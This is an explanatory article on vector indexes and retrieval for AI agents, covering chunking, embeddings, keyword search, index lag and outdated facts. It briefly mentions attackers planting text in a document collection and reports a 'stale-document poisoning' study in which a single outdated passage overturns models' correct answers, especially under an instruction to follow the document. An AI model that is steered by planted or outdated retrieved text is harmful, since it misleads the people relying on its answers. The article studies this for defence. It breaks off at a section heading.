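# Vector indexes for AI agents: stale entries, poisoned documents, and when keyword search is enough

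## How an agent retrieves documents from a vector index

A vector index is a database that stores each passage of a text collection as a list of numbers, arranged so that a program can quickly find the passages closest in meaning to a question. AI agents use these indexes to look things up. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search function or a command that opens a file, and chooses each next step based on the results. A model's training data does not normally include a company's handbook, mail or last week's meeting notes, so the agent has to fetch that text while it works. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program retrieves passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer.

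A hypothetical company has a 10,000-page handbook, stored as long chapter files that employees edit. One page says customers have 30 days to return a product for a refund. The company shortens the period to 14 days, and an employee corrects the page. A customer then asks the company's customer-service agent, "How long do customers have to return a product?" The agent could answer 14 or 30 days, depending on the software that gets text from the handbook to the model.

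### Chunks and embeddings

An indexing program splits source documents (the original texts in a folder, wiki or mailbox) into chunks, which are the passages that the index stores and returns. A single list of numbers for a whole chapter would blur dozens of topics together, and the chapter would take up much of the model's input. Engineers measure chunks in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word.

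OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to its hosted search service, lists a default chunk size of 800 tokens, with 400 tokens of overlap between consecutive chunks. The chunks overlap so that a sentence cut off at the edge of one appears whole in another. If the handbook's pages average 600 tokens, the collection comes to 6 million tokens. A new chunk starts every 400 tokens, which makes about 15,000 chunks. Nearly every sentence appears in two chunks, so the one-word correction on the refund page leaves two index entries out of date.

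Overlap between chunks may not be worth having. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani and Moslonka (2026) varied chunk size, overlap and cutting method on questions with answers in Wikipedia. An overlap of 10 to 20% made no measurable difference to the answers, while a 20% overlap produced 1.25 times as many chunks. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's 50% overlap doubles the number. Cutting at sentence boundaries did as well as merging neighbouring sentences on the same subject, which needs more computation, at least up to about 5,000 tokens of retrieved text. Their retriever used a learned form of word matching rather than embeddings, so these results are only a reasonable guess for a vector index.

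The program next passes each chunk to an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The length varies by model and setting. OpenAI lists 256 numbers as the default for its file search tool, and other systems use several thousand. The individual numbers have no readable meaning. The program stores the embedding with the chunk's text, the name of the source file and sometimes a few labels, such as a date or a department.

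Everything in the index is therefore a copy derived from the source at one moment. Correcting the refund page changes only the source file, and the index copy stays out of date until a program splits, embeds and stores the page again.

### Cosine similarity

When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers, and the search ranks chunks by how close their lists are to it. This is semantic search. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow from the origin and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

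cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding, d is the chunk's embedding, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns refunds and the second for how much it concerns delivery. With made-up values, the handbook search might look like this:

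| Text | Embedding | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| "How long do customers have to return a product?" | (3, 1) | |
| Refund page, 30 days | (4, 1) | 0.997 |
| Refund page, 14 days | (4, 2) | 0.990 |
| Courier collection times | (1, 4) | 0.537 |

For the 30-day text, the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13. The arrows have lengths √10 and √17, whose product is about 13.04, so the score is 13 / 13.04, or about 0.997. An embedding of (8, 2) would score the same because only direction affects the score.

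The search correctly excludes the courier page, but it scores the outdated refund text 0.007 higher than the current one, a difference unrelated to which policy is in force.

Embeddings can match a question to a text on the same subject even when the two share no words. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on shared words and 65% on cosine similarity, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on shared words and 28% on cosine similarity.

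They are much worse at picking up which number the text contains. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers identical except for a number. For a question about who owns over 15% of a company, one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other gives the same investor 5%. On average across the models and several number formats, the right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On two-digit whole numbers, like those in the refund policy, the average was 52.5% and the best model reached 55.2%. The refund question is harder in that it mentions no number. Both versions of the page answer it equally well, so even an embedding model with perfect numeracy would have no basis for ranking the version with 14 higher.

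Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in topic. It compares only their embeddings, which don't record whether a text is true, whether it is still in force or who may read it. A date in the text is embedded like any other words, so engineers have to supply this information separately. OpenAI's service lets a developer attach attributes to each file and restrict a search before ranking starts, for example to a date range, but the filter is only as accurate as the attached dates. Permissions also need their own control. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats access control as a separate layer from the protection of retrieval. It also describes how attackers who can write to a collection plant text for the search to find.

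### Searching a graph of neighbours

The simplest way to find the nearest embeddings is to compare the question's embedding with every one in the index. This is fast enough for a single handbook. Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*, timed a full comparison at 22 milliseconds for 60,000 lists of 784 numbers, four times as many entries as the handbook has chunks. But the time grows in proportion to the size of the collection, and a large company's mail can run to tens of millions of chunks. Big indexes therefore use approximate search, which makes far fewer comparisons but sometimes misses a true neighbour. Recall is the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds.

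Malkov and Yashunin's own method, hierarchical navigable small world graphs (HNSW), is among the most common. Each embedding is a point in a network, linked to a limited number of nearby points. A search starts at a fixed entry point, compares the question with that point's neighbours, moves to the closest one and repeats until no neighbour is closer. Crossing a huge network in short steps would take too long, so HNSW uses several layers. The top layer has few points and long links. Each layer below has more points and shorter links, and the bottom layer contains every point. The search gets as close as it can on one layer, then continues from there on the next. On the bottom layer it keeps a list of good candidates so that it can continue from another if one leads to a dead end.

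Insertion works in much the same way. The program searches for the new embedding's nearest neighbours, links them in both directions, and trims the links of any neighbour that now has too many. Each point is both a possible result and part of the route to other results, so removing one can cut the route to chunks that are still valid. The 2016 paper sets out five algorithms for inserting, searching and choosing neighbours, but none for deleting. Updates have the same problem. An edited chunk gets a new embedding that generally belongs elsewhere in the network, so updating an entry means deleting one point and inserting another.

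### What the model receives

The search returns the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k. Some systems first rerank a longer list of candidates by rescoring them with a slower, more accurate model. The chunks then go to the reader, the language model that answers or acts on them. OpenAI's file search tool passes on at most 20 chunks by default, or up to 16,000 tokens at 800 tokens per chunk.

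Retrieving more passages (a larger k) raises the chance of including the right one but also adds more irrelevant text. Bennani and Moslonka told the model answering from the retrieved text to output "NONE" whenever that text was insufficient. The share of "NONE" responses fell from about 30% with 500 tokens of text to about 11% with 10,000. Answer quality held steady up to 2,500 tokens, then fell by 4 to 5% as the text grew to 10,000. They used a small model from 2024 and warn that the turning point differs between models, so the 2,500-token figure may not hold for others.

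In a plain pipeline, the reader receives only these chunks from the collection. If the 14-day text ranks twenty-first or is not yet in the index, nothing in the reader's input indicates that it exists.

### Keyword search: BM25 and grep

Keyword search matches words instead of embeddings. Its standard ranking formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s and remains a common baseline. For each word of the query, it multiplies the word's rarity in the collection by a measure of how often the word occurs in the chunk, and then adds up the results:

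score = Σ rarity(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times word w occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length, and A is the average chunk length. The constants k₁ and b are settings, often around 1.2 and 0.75. Rarity is usually ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. If "refund" occurs in 60 of the handbook's 15,000 chunks and "days" in 3,000, their rarities are 5.5 and 1.6, so a match on "refund" counts more than three times as much. Each additional occurrence of a word adds less to the score than the one before. In a chunk of average length, with k₁ set to 1.2, one occurrence multiplies the rarity by 1 and three multiply it by 1.57. The multiplier stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs.

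BM25 doesn't match synonyms, so when a customer asks about returning a product, it misses a page that mentions only refunds and money back. It also gives the two versions of the policy the same score, because they differ only in one number and the question contains neither number.

BM25 is fast because it uses a word index, a prepared list of which chunks contain each word and how often. Like the vector index, this list is a derived copy, so an edit to the refund page does not appear in it until a program updates it. The list needs no embedding model and takes little compute to rebuild.

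Grep, a command-line tool from the 1970s, has no index. It reads the files during each search and prints every line that matches a pattern. The command `grep -rn "refund" handbook/ | grep "days"` finds the handbook lines that contain "refund" and keeps those that also contain "days". Once the employee saves the correction, the next search prints 14. But grep does not rank its results, and a pattern as common as "customer" would return thousands of lines. It also misses paraphrases, as BM25 does, and reads the whole collection each time.

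### Hybrid retrieval

Embeddings tend to miss rare terms and identifiers such as product codes, and keyword search misses paraphrase, so many systems run both and merge the results. A BM25 score of 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 are on different scales, so reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only positions. It gives each chunk 1 / (60 + rank) for each list it appears in and adds the results. In the worked example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a document in third place for BM25 and seventh for semantic search gets 1/63 + 1/67, or about 0.031. A chunk that comes first in one list and is absent from the other gets only 1/61, about 0.016, so it ranks below one that both searches place moderately high.

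Merging the two lists can hurt when one of them is already right. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) found that several widely used search products recommend reciprocal rank fusion or offer no other merging method. They then measured how merging affects individual queries in seven test collections. Their best method was a weighted average of rescaled scores that favoured the embeddings. With their main embedding model, it beat semantic search alone on average in all seven collections, but it ranked relevant documents lower than semantic search did on 8 to 21% of queries. Merging does not affect the refund problem, because nothing in either search method would put the current policy first.

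### Fixed pipelines and search loops

In a fixed pipeline, software sends the user's question to the index once and passes the top k results to a model, which writes the answer. In an agent, the model also controls the search, deciding what to search for, how many queries to send and whether the results are good enough (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026, *Is Grep All You Need?*). Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results is called the harness, and it can greatly affect accuracy. In Sen and colleagues' tests on conversation logs, Claude Opus 4.6 with grep answered 93.1% of questions correctly in one harness and 76.7% in another.

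An agent can recover from a poor first search by searching again. For the refund question, it might query the vector index for "return period", notice the word "refund" in the results, run grep for it, open the file with the most promising line and read the surrounding paragraphs.

The loop takes time and money, and more of both as the collection grows. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only command-line tools and raw files, with no index, and set it 100 hard research questions. With about 100,000 documents, it made 38.5 tool calls per question. When they doubled the collection by adding unrelated web pages, the calls rose to 86.9 per question and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy fell to 37.5%, and the agent reached its call limit on 20 of the questions. A 10,000-page handbook is far smaller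 than these collections, but a company's complete mail archive may be close to their size or larger.

Direct access to files also gives an agent information that embeddings lack. Anthropic's engineers say that folder names and timestamps help show what a file is for and whether it is relevant, and that searching live files avoids the problem of a stale index. An agent that lists the handbook folder could see that somebody edited the refund chapter yesterday. But it may have no reason to look if it has already retrieved a chunk that gives customers 30 days, because that seems like a complete answer.

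## Documents that change after they are indexed

Index lag is the time between when an edit to a document is saved and when a search can return the new version. Until a corrected refund page is indexed, for example, the agent can keep telling customers that they have 30 days to get a refund. New documents have a lag too, because they have no index entry until they are embedded.

### Why an index falls behind

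Many indexes update on a schedule. If a company rebuilds its index every Sunday night, a correction saved on Monday morning takes almost a week to reach the index. Hosted services can have the same delay. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, tells users of its Bedrock knowledge bases to run a sync each time they add, change or remove a file. Each sync processes only what has changed since the last one, but no change reaches the index until it runs.

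The wait can be shorter if the wiki or mail server notifies the indexing program when something changes, so that the program can fetch the new version. However, some notifications never arrive. Google's *Push Notifications*, a guide for developers who work with Gmail, gives a limit of one notification per second for each mailbox, and Gmail drops any above that rate. The guide also warns of occasional delays and losses, and advises programs to check for changes themselves after a quiet period. Subscriptions to changes in Google Drive expire, often within hours or days, according to a reply in the forum thread *Google drive watch channel not sending updates anymore*. An expired subscription looks the same to the indexing program as a week without edits. A missed notification can cause a longer lag than a weekly schedule, since the page stays out of date until somebody edits it again or the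 company rebuilds the whole index.

Even when the notification arrives, the program still has to split, embed and insert the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends deleting all of a document's old chunks before inserting the new ones, so that no outdated fragments remain. It also notes that a vector database spread over several machines may not make new entries searchable immediately. If the program deletes the old chunks before the new ones become searchable, the agent may briefly find neither version of the refund page.

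A small edit can move the boundaries of many chunks. The program then has to re-embed text that nobody changed, which makes updates more expensive and gives the company a reason to update less often.

### How much of the index is out of date

Search engines faced this problem with their copies of the web. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how often a program must revisit pages to keep its copies current. They define freshness as the share of copies that match their sources. Suppose that each page changes at random, at an average rate of λ times a day, and that the program refreshes every page once every I days. The probability that a page is still unchanged t days after a refresh is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the I days between refreshes gives:

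average freshness = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

If each page of the handbook changes every 30 days on average, λ is 1/30. With a weekly rebuild, λI is 7/30, or 0.233, and average freshness is 0.892. At a typical moment, the index is out of date for about 11% of the pages, or roughly 1,080 of the 10,000.

| Rebuild interval | Out of date on average | Out of date just before a rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.6% | 3.3% |
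| 7 days | 10.8% | 20.8% |
| 30 days | 36.8% | 63.2% |

When rebuilds are much more frequent than changes, the average share of pages out of date is close to λI/2, so halving the interval between rebuilds roughly halves that share. To keep 80% of the pages current, λI must be below 0.46, which for this handbook means a rebuild about every 14 days.

Refreshing at regular intervals also keeps more of the index up to date. When refreshes happen at random times, the expected fraction that is up to date is 1/(1 + λI). If employees start the rebuild by hand at random times, once a week on average, about 19% of the handbook is out of date instead of 11%.

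The formula assumes that all pages change at the same rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that when the rates differ, refreshing every page equally often always gives higher freshness than refreshing each page in proportion to how often it changes. In one of their examples, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the program can make five refreshes a day in total. The best allocation is 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 refreshes. The fastest-changing page gets none because each new copy would soon be out of date. This result treats all pages as equally important. A company would probably still want a current copy of a price list, however often it changes, and could have the agent read that file directly.

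Treating changes as random and independent (a Poisson process) is also an assumption. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked it by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every 10 days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted distribution. They could not check pages that change several times a day or less than once in four months. The assumption is still the most standard in crawling research, according to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025). It may fit a handbook less well than the web, because companies often revise many policies at once. If 2,000 pages change on 1 January, their index entries are all out of date until the next rebuild, whatever the average rate of change over the year.

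An out-of-date page doesn't always produce a wrong answer, since the edit may have only corrected a typo. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, downloaded web pages repeatedly over seven days and estimated how fast they changed. For questions about corporate and policy facts, the estimated half-life was 16 days, meaning that half of the pages would change within that time. That is an average of 23 days between changes, close to the 30 days assumed for the handbook. But pages for "timeless" questions, such as historical facts, had a half-life of only 22 days, so many of the changes can't have mattered. A language model was used to assess 396 of the changes, and it rated 34.3% as affecting the answer. At that rate, if 11% of a handbook's pages were out of date, about 4% of all its pages would have an error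 that matters. The true figure is probably higher, because the web sample included changes to rotating banners and view counters, which a handbook doesn't have.

### Questions about documents missing from the index

*LENS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of an outdated index by indexing 5,416 Wikipedia articles, expanding the collection to 10,808, and continuing to use the old index. Each question required facts from at least two articles, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

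| Search method | Correct with a current index | Correct with the old index |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.4% | 2.4% |
| Hybrid retrieval | 42.4% | 13.6% |
| Agent searching the raw files | 72.0% | 72.8% |
| LENS, also searching the raw files | 69.6% | 67.2% |

The drops of 28.0 and 28.8 points apply only to the 125 questions that Wang and colleagues added with the new articles. The old index still covers the 125 older questions, so including them would roughly halve the drops, to about 14 points. The last two methods use no index, so their small differences are probably variation between runs.

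A large drop was almost inevitable, since an index can't return an article it doesn't contain. BM25 is affected as much as hybrid retrieval because both search a stored copy, unlike grep, which reads the files directly.

The table is weaker evidence that searching raw files is better in general. The methods that do so were already far ahead when the index was current, and the agent could search several times before answering. They were also slower. On a larger collection of 21,424 articles, the agent took 55 seconds and used 11,800 tokens per question, compared with 14 seconds and 1,400 tokens for hybrid retrieval. Building the hybrid index for that collection took 5.7 seconds, so a company with a similar collection could rebuild it whenever documents arrive.

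The experiment also doesn't cover the refund problem, because Wang and colleagues added articles but never edited or removed any. When an article is missing, the reader may notice that the retrieved text doesn't answer the question, whereas an outdated refund page appears to answer it but gives the wrong number.

### Re-embedding only the chunks that changed

A program can embed only the chunks that changed instead of rebuilding the whole index. It usually finds them by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a standard function such as SHA-256, two different texts practically never share one.

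When somebody saves a document, the program cuts the new version into chunks, hashes each one and compares the hashes with those stored for the previous version. It keeps the existing embeddings for chunks whose hashes match, embeds the rest and removes entries for chunks that are no longer in the document. Some systems keep the old entries instead. The one in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) flags entries from the latest version and searches only those.

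This works well if an edit changes only a few chunks. In the handbook, replacing "30" with "14" leaves the page's length unchanged, so only the two overlapping chunks that contain the number get new hashes. But suppose an employee adds a 20-token sentence at the start of a 60,000-token chapter, which the program splits every 400 tokens. Every later boundary now falls 20 tokens earlier in the old text, so all 150 or so chunks get new hashes, although nearly all of the words are the same.

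*Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this on prose. It compares three ways of splitting text into chunks, using 120 pairs of consecutive versions of Chinese and English Wikipedia articles. Fixed-size chunking cuts after a set number of tokens. Paragraph-first chunking cuts at paragraph breaks where it can and combines short paragraphs. Content-defined chunking chooses each cut from a fingerprint of the nearby words, so an edit elsewhere tends to leave the cut in place.

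| English articles | Fixed-size | Paragraph-first | Content-defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text re-embedded, all edits | 57% | 38% | 43% |
| Text re-embedded, edits of up to 5% | 46% | 25% | 27% |
| Questions with sufficient evidence retrieved | 96.7% | 96.8% | 95.0% |

In one article, an edit to 0.13% of the text meant re-embedding 49% of it with fixed-size chunking, against 8% with paragraph-first chunking. The position of the edit explains much of this. When Bian and colleagues inserted 1% of new text at the start of an article, fixed-size chunking required re-embedding everything, compared with about 12% when they inserted it at the end. The other two methods they tested stayed below 30% wherever the text was inserted, because their chunk boundaries soon lined up with the old ones again.

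Paragraph-first chunking is a sensible default for a handbook that people edit often. It reduced re-embedding without a measurable loss in retrieval, though the sample is too small to rule out a loss of a few points. Its advantage over content-defined chunking depends on the settings. Raising the target chunk size from 400 to 448 tokens increased its re-embedded share from 38% to 46%, slightly above the 44% for content-defined chunking at a comparable setting. Adding overlap between fixed-size chunks didn't reduce the re-embedded share and increased the total text to embed by 10 to 26%.

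### Which edits change the search results

A program could save more work by postponing the re-embedding of edits that don't affect search. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?*, studied whether a program can identify these edits before computing a new embedding. Their benchmark, CIPBench, contains 8,936 updates to 2,366 functions (short, named blocks of code) from 10 open-source software projects. The queries are the texts of bug reports and feature requests, and the correct results are the functions each one concerned.

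They followed each function through three steps:

1. They classified its edits. Some changed only comments or formatting, some changed how the function works, and some changed its signature, the line that gives its name and inputs.
2. They measured how far its embedding moved, as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the first and last versions. Signature changes usually moved it furthest. In one project, the median movement was 0.144 for signature changes and 0.002 for minor edits.
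3. They replaced the old embedding with the new one and checked whether any query gained or lost a correct function in its top 10 results.

Code changes only loosely predict how far a function's embedding moves, and that movement only loosely predicts whether search results change. In the project aiohttp, 28 of the 43 functions with signature changes ended with the same embedding they started with, because programmers had later undone the edits. A large movement often has no effect if the function rarely appears in search results. Among functions that were already in the top 10 for at least three queries and whose embeddings moved more than the project's median, results changed for 23 to 56%, depending on the project. A small movement can matter when a function is near the cutoff. In the project flask, a movement of only 0.019 coincided with a query losing half of its correct results. Small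 edits can also add up. Another flask function moved 0.177 over four updates, with no single movement larger than 0.112, and its query lost its only correct result.

Zhao and colleagues then supposed that a program could re-embed only 30% of the functions. They counted a query as harmed if it would lose at least a tenth of its correct results compared with re-embedding everything. Choosing functions at random harmed 7.3% of queries on average, and choosing the most recently edited ones harmed 7.6%. Choosing those with the most substantial edits in their history harmed 4.0%, and choosing those that often appear in search results harmed 6.0%. Combining these last two signals with two others did no better than edit history alone.

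This seems to contradict Cho and Garcia-Molina's advice to neglect pages that change too often because the two studies measure different things. Cho and Garcia-Molina average over a long period in which a refreshed page soon changes again, while Zhao and colleagues test results immediately after a single refresh. Edit history is therefore a good guide to which entries differ most from their sources, but not to how long a new copy will stay current.

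Comparing hashes was the only completely safe way to skip work. A function whose text has returned to the indexed version needs no new embedding. This covered 49.2% of the functions in aiohttp, which was unusual. The saving was below 3% in six of the ten projects, and zero in two of those six.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to prose. Bian and colleagues measured how much text needs re-embedding after an edit to an article, but not which edits change the search results. They also excluded reverted versions, so we can't tell from their data how often hashes would save work as they did for aiohttp. One result from the code study suggests caution, because edits to comments, which are prose inside a program, changed the search results for two of four functions in flask and two of three in another project. Even for code, which edits matter depends on the embedding model. When Zhao and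 colleagues repeated the test with two other models, the sets of affected functions overlapped with the original set by only 23% on average.

Correcting the refund period from 30 to 14 probably moves the embedding very little, so the page would rank about as high as before. By CIPBench's measure, which counts only the items that a search returns, the edit has no effect. But the reader would still receive the old text and give customers the wrong period. The old embedding is good enough to find the page, so a system that postpones re-embedding should either replace the stored text at once, which requires no embedding model, or use the index only to find the page and then read the current file.

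### What a hash comparison misses

A hash detects changes only in the text used to compute it. The system in *LiveVectorLake* (2026) ignores capitalization and spacing when it computes hashes, so if an editor corrects "polish customers" to "Polish customers", it keeps the old entry. That is usually harmless, but missing a change to a heading can be more serious. If an employee renames a section from "Refunds" to "Refunds before 2026", a chunk further down the section may keep the same words and hash even though its meaning has changed. Including the section's heading in each chunk prevents this, but the system then has to re-embed the whole section when the heading changes.

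The program also has to compare labels such as dates and access permissions separately if they are not part of the hashed text. It has to compare the name of the embedding model too, because a new model gives the same text a different embedding. A deleted file has no new version to hash, so the program has to compare the list of files with the list of entries to detect the deletion.

Some indexes also store summaries that a language model wrote from groups of chunks. In *EraRAG* (2025), the summaries form a hierarchy in which higher levels summarize lower ones. When new chunks arrive, the system rewrites the summaries of the groups they join, then the affected summaries above them. A program that updated only the chunks would leave outdated summaries, such as one that still gives customers 30 days.

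A hash comparison also can't detect a page that has become wrong without being edited. If the handbook's FAQ also gives the figure as 30 days and nobody corrects it after that figure changes, its hash still matches and the outdated text stays in the index.

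## Old and new versions of a fact in the same index

An index can match its source documents exactly and still give customers the wrong refund period. Suppose it contains the corrected handbook page, but the company's FAQ still lists the period as 30 days. A 2024 email announces the 30-day period to all staff, and the minutes of an old meeting explain why managers chose it. The company should correct the FAQ but leave the email and minutes unedited, because they are accurate records of what people wrote at the time. All three documents contain a superseded statement, meaning one that was once true but has been replaced by a newer one.

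Rebuilding the index every hour wouldn't help, because every entry already matches its source. Reading the files directly avoids index lag, but a grep for "refund" still prints both the 14-day line and the 30-day lines.

### Why similarity can't pick the current version

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often a search ranks the outdated version of a fact first. It uses Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team, a company's owner or a country's head of government. Murshed wrote each version as a short sentence with no date in the text, stored all the versions together, and asked for the current value with questions like "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?"

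On the 468 test facts, embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions and the current version first for 46.4%. Most of the facts had two versions, so picking one at random would have been right about 48% of the time. BM25 did slightly worse, ranking an outdated version first for 59.2%. As with the refund question, every version matches the question about equally well, and merging the embedding and BM25 rankings wouldn't change that.

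The top five results included the current version for 98.5% of questions with embeddings and for all of them with BM25. But for at least 97% of questions, the top five contained both a current and an outdated version, so whatever reads the results has to choose between them.

A program could instead check each new statement for conflicts with those already stored. It would then have to distinguish contradictions from paraphrases, and similarity is no better at this. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) compared pairs of statements while developing a memory system called MemStrata. The average cosine similarity was 0.812 for 22 contradictory pairs and 0.800 for 32 pairs that said the same thing in different words. Contradictory statements can be more similar than paraphrases because they may differ by only one word, as with "port 8000" and "port 8080", while a paraphrase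 may change most of the words.

The difference of 0.012 is too small to mean much, since both groups ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0. Because the groups overlap, no similarity threshold is safe. Even if the program accepted only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.98 as restatements, it would be wrong about 5 of the 15 it accepted.

### Re-ranking by date

The obvious remedy is to use dates. Murshed took the two most similar results for each question and put the newer one first. With embeddings, the current version then ranked first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%. With BM25, it ranked first for 93.6%, up from 40.0%.

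Re-ranking by date can fail when it covers too few results or too many. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, re-ranking the embedding results by date was right only 53.3% of the time, because the newest version was often not among the two candidates. Reordering more results can move recent statements about other subjects to the top. A later study, *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026), tested this with 130 facts drawn from software fixes. Sorting a larger pool of results by date reduced the share of correct answers from 61.5% to 50.8%, and the model attempted to answer only 72 of the questions.

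Re-ranking by date also works only if the dates are correct. When Murshed shuffled the dates among the statements, the share of cases in which the current version ranked first fell to 48.4%, about the same as without re-ranking. Dates that are wrong by mistake or forged by an attacker can have the same effect.

A date can also be correct but record the wrong event. StaleBench stores the year each fact became true, but a file system usually records when somebody last saved the file. If an employee fixes a spelling mistake in the FAQ today, its 30-day answer will appear to be the company's newest statement about refunds. *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a document published in 2023 may discuss events of 2020, and one from 2018 may state a fact that stays true until 2022.

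### What the reader does with both versions

Re-ranking changes the order of the results but leaves the old versions among them. Murshed gave the top five results to two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, and counted their correct answers. The last row of the table is for an index that keeps only the newest version of each fact.

| Method | Current version first | Qwen, no dates shown | GLM, no dates shown | Qwen, dates shown | GLM, dates shown |
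|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Re-ranked by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Newest version only | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Re-ranking doubled the share of correct first results, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 23 points. Qwen tended to answer with whichever version it read last, and re-ranking puts the current version first. Murshed confirmed this tendency with pairs of statements. Qwen answered correctly 99.1% of the time when it received only the current statement, 85.0% when the current statement came last, and 31.4% when it came first. Reversing the order of the re-ranked results raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.9% to 70.3%.

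GLM was much less sensitive to order, but the contradiction also lowered its accuracy, from 98.7% with the current statement alone to about 60% with an outdated one beside it, in either order.

Showing the year next to each statement almost eliminated the problem, and re-ranking then made no useful difference. This fix is easy to add to any system that already stores reliable dates. Without dates, even a much better reader would have to guess between two statements that differ only in the value, unless it already knew the answer.

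Company documents are longer and messier than these one-sentence statements. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a test from invented emails, chats and reports. Each question came with one document containing the correct answer and others that were outdated, false or irrelevant. Three models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered 11 to 18% of questions correctly when given five documents, and 7 to 11% when given ten. The models received a document's date only if its text mentioned one. Outdated documents caused only some of the errors, and larger models would probably do better, so these figures mainly suggest that small models have difficulty sorting out conflicting documents.

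### When the reader sees only the outdated document

Sometimes the search returns only the old version. When Murshed supplied only an outdated statement and no date, neither model gave a single correct answer.

For public facts, a model may know the current answer from its training. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether an outdated document can make it abandon that answer. They collected 317 reversals from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. A legal reversal of this kind came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to government agencies' interpretations of the law.

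The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. They then asked again with one outdated document. With a neutral prompt, 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's were no longer correct. When they also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Each percentage is based on just over 50 questions.

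That instruction resembles the one many developers give a company's agent so that it answers from the handbook rather than its training data. Larger models were not reliably safer. With the instruction, the outdated document overturned 91% of Llama-3.1-70B's correct medical answers and 85% of Qwen2.5-72B's. In the other three subjects, the rates for the four Llama and Qwen models ranged from 17% to 62%.

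An outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version), the newest model in the study, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't give the prompt wording for this test, so we can't tell whether the medical result came from a neutral prompt or one that told the model to follow the document. To test whether models' own knowledge was current, they also asked 12 other models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, medical questions without any document. Accuracy on recent reversals ranged from 61% to 90%.

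The experiment was very artificial. Each "document" was a single sentence made from a template, such as "Retrieved documentation from" followed by a year and a recommendation. The model received only one document and couldn't search again. An agent would often retrieve several passages, and a contradiction between them might prompt it to check. The experiment shows that a single outdated passage can override correct knowledge, but the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in deployed systems.

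Models also follow current documents. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical document with a current one, six Llama and Qwen models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions. Telling an agent to trust its own knowledge over retrieved documents would therefore lose most of the benefit of retrieval.

A model can label an outdated document "uncertain" and still fail to give the current answer. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated medical documents "uncertain". For 49 of those 76, it had answered the question correctly without a document. When told to follow the document, it failed to give the current answer to 36 of those 49 questions.

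### Dates compared with explicit end dates

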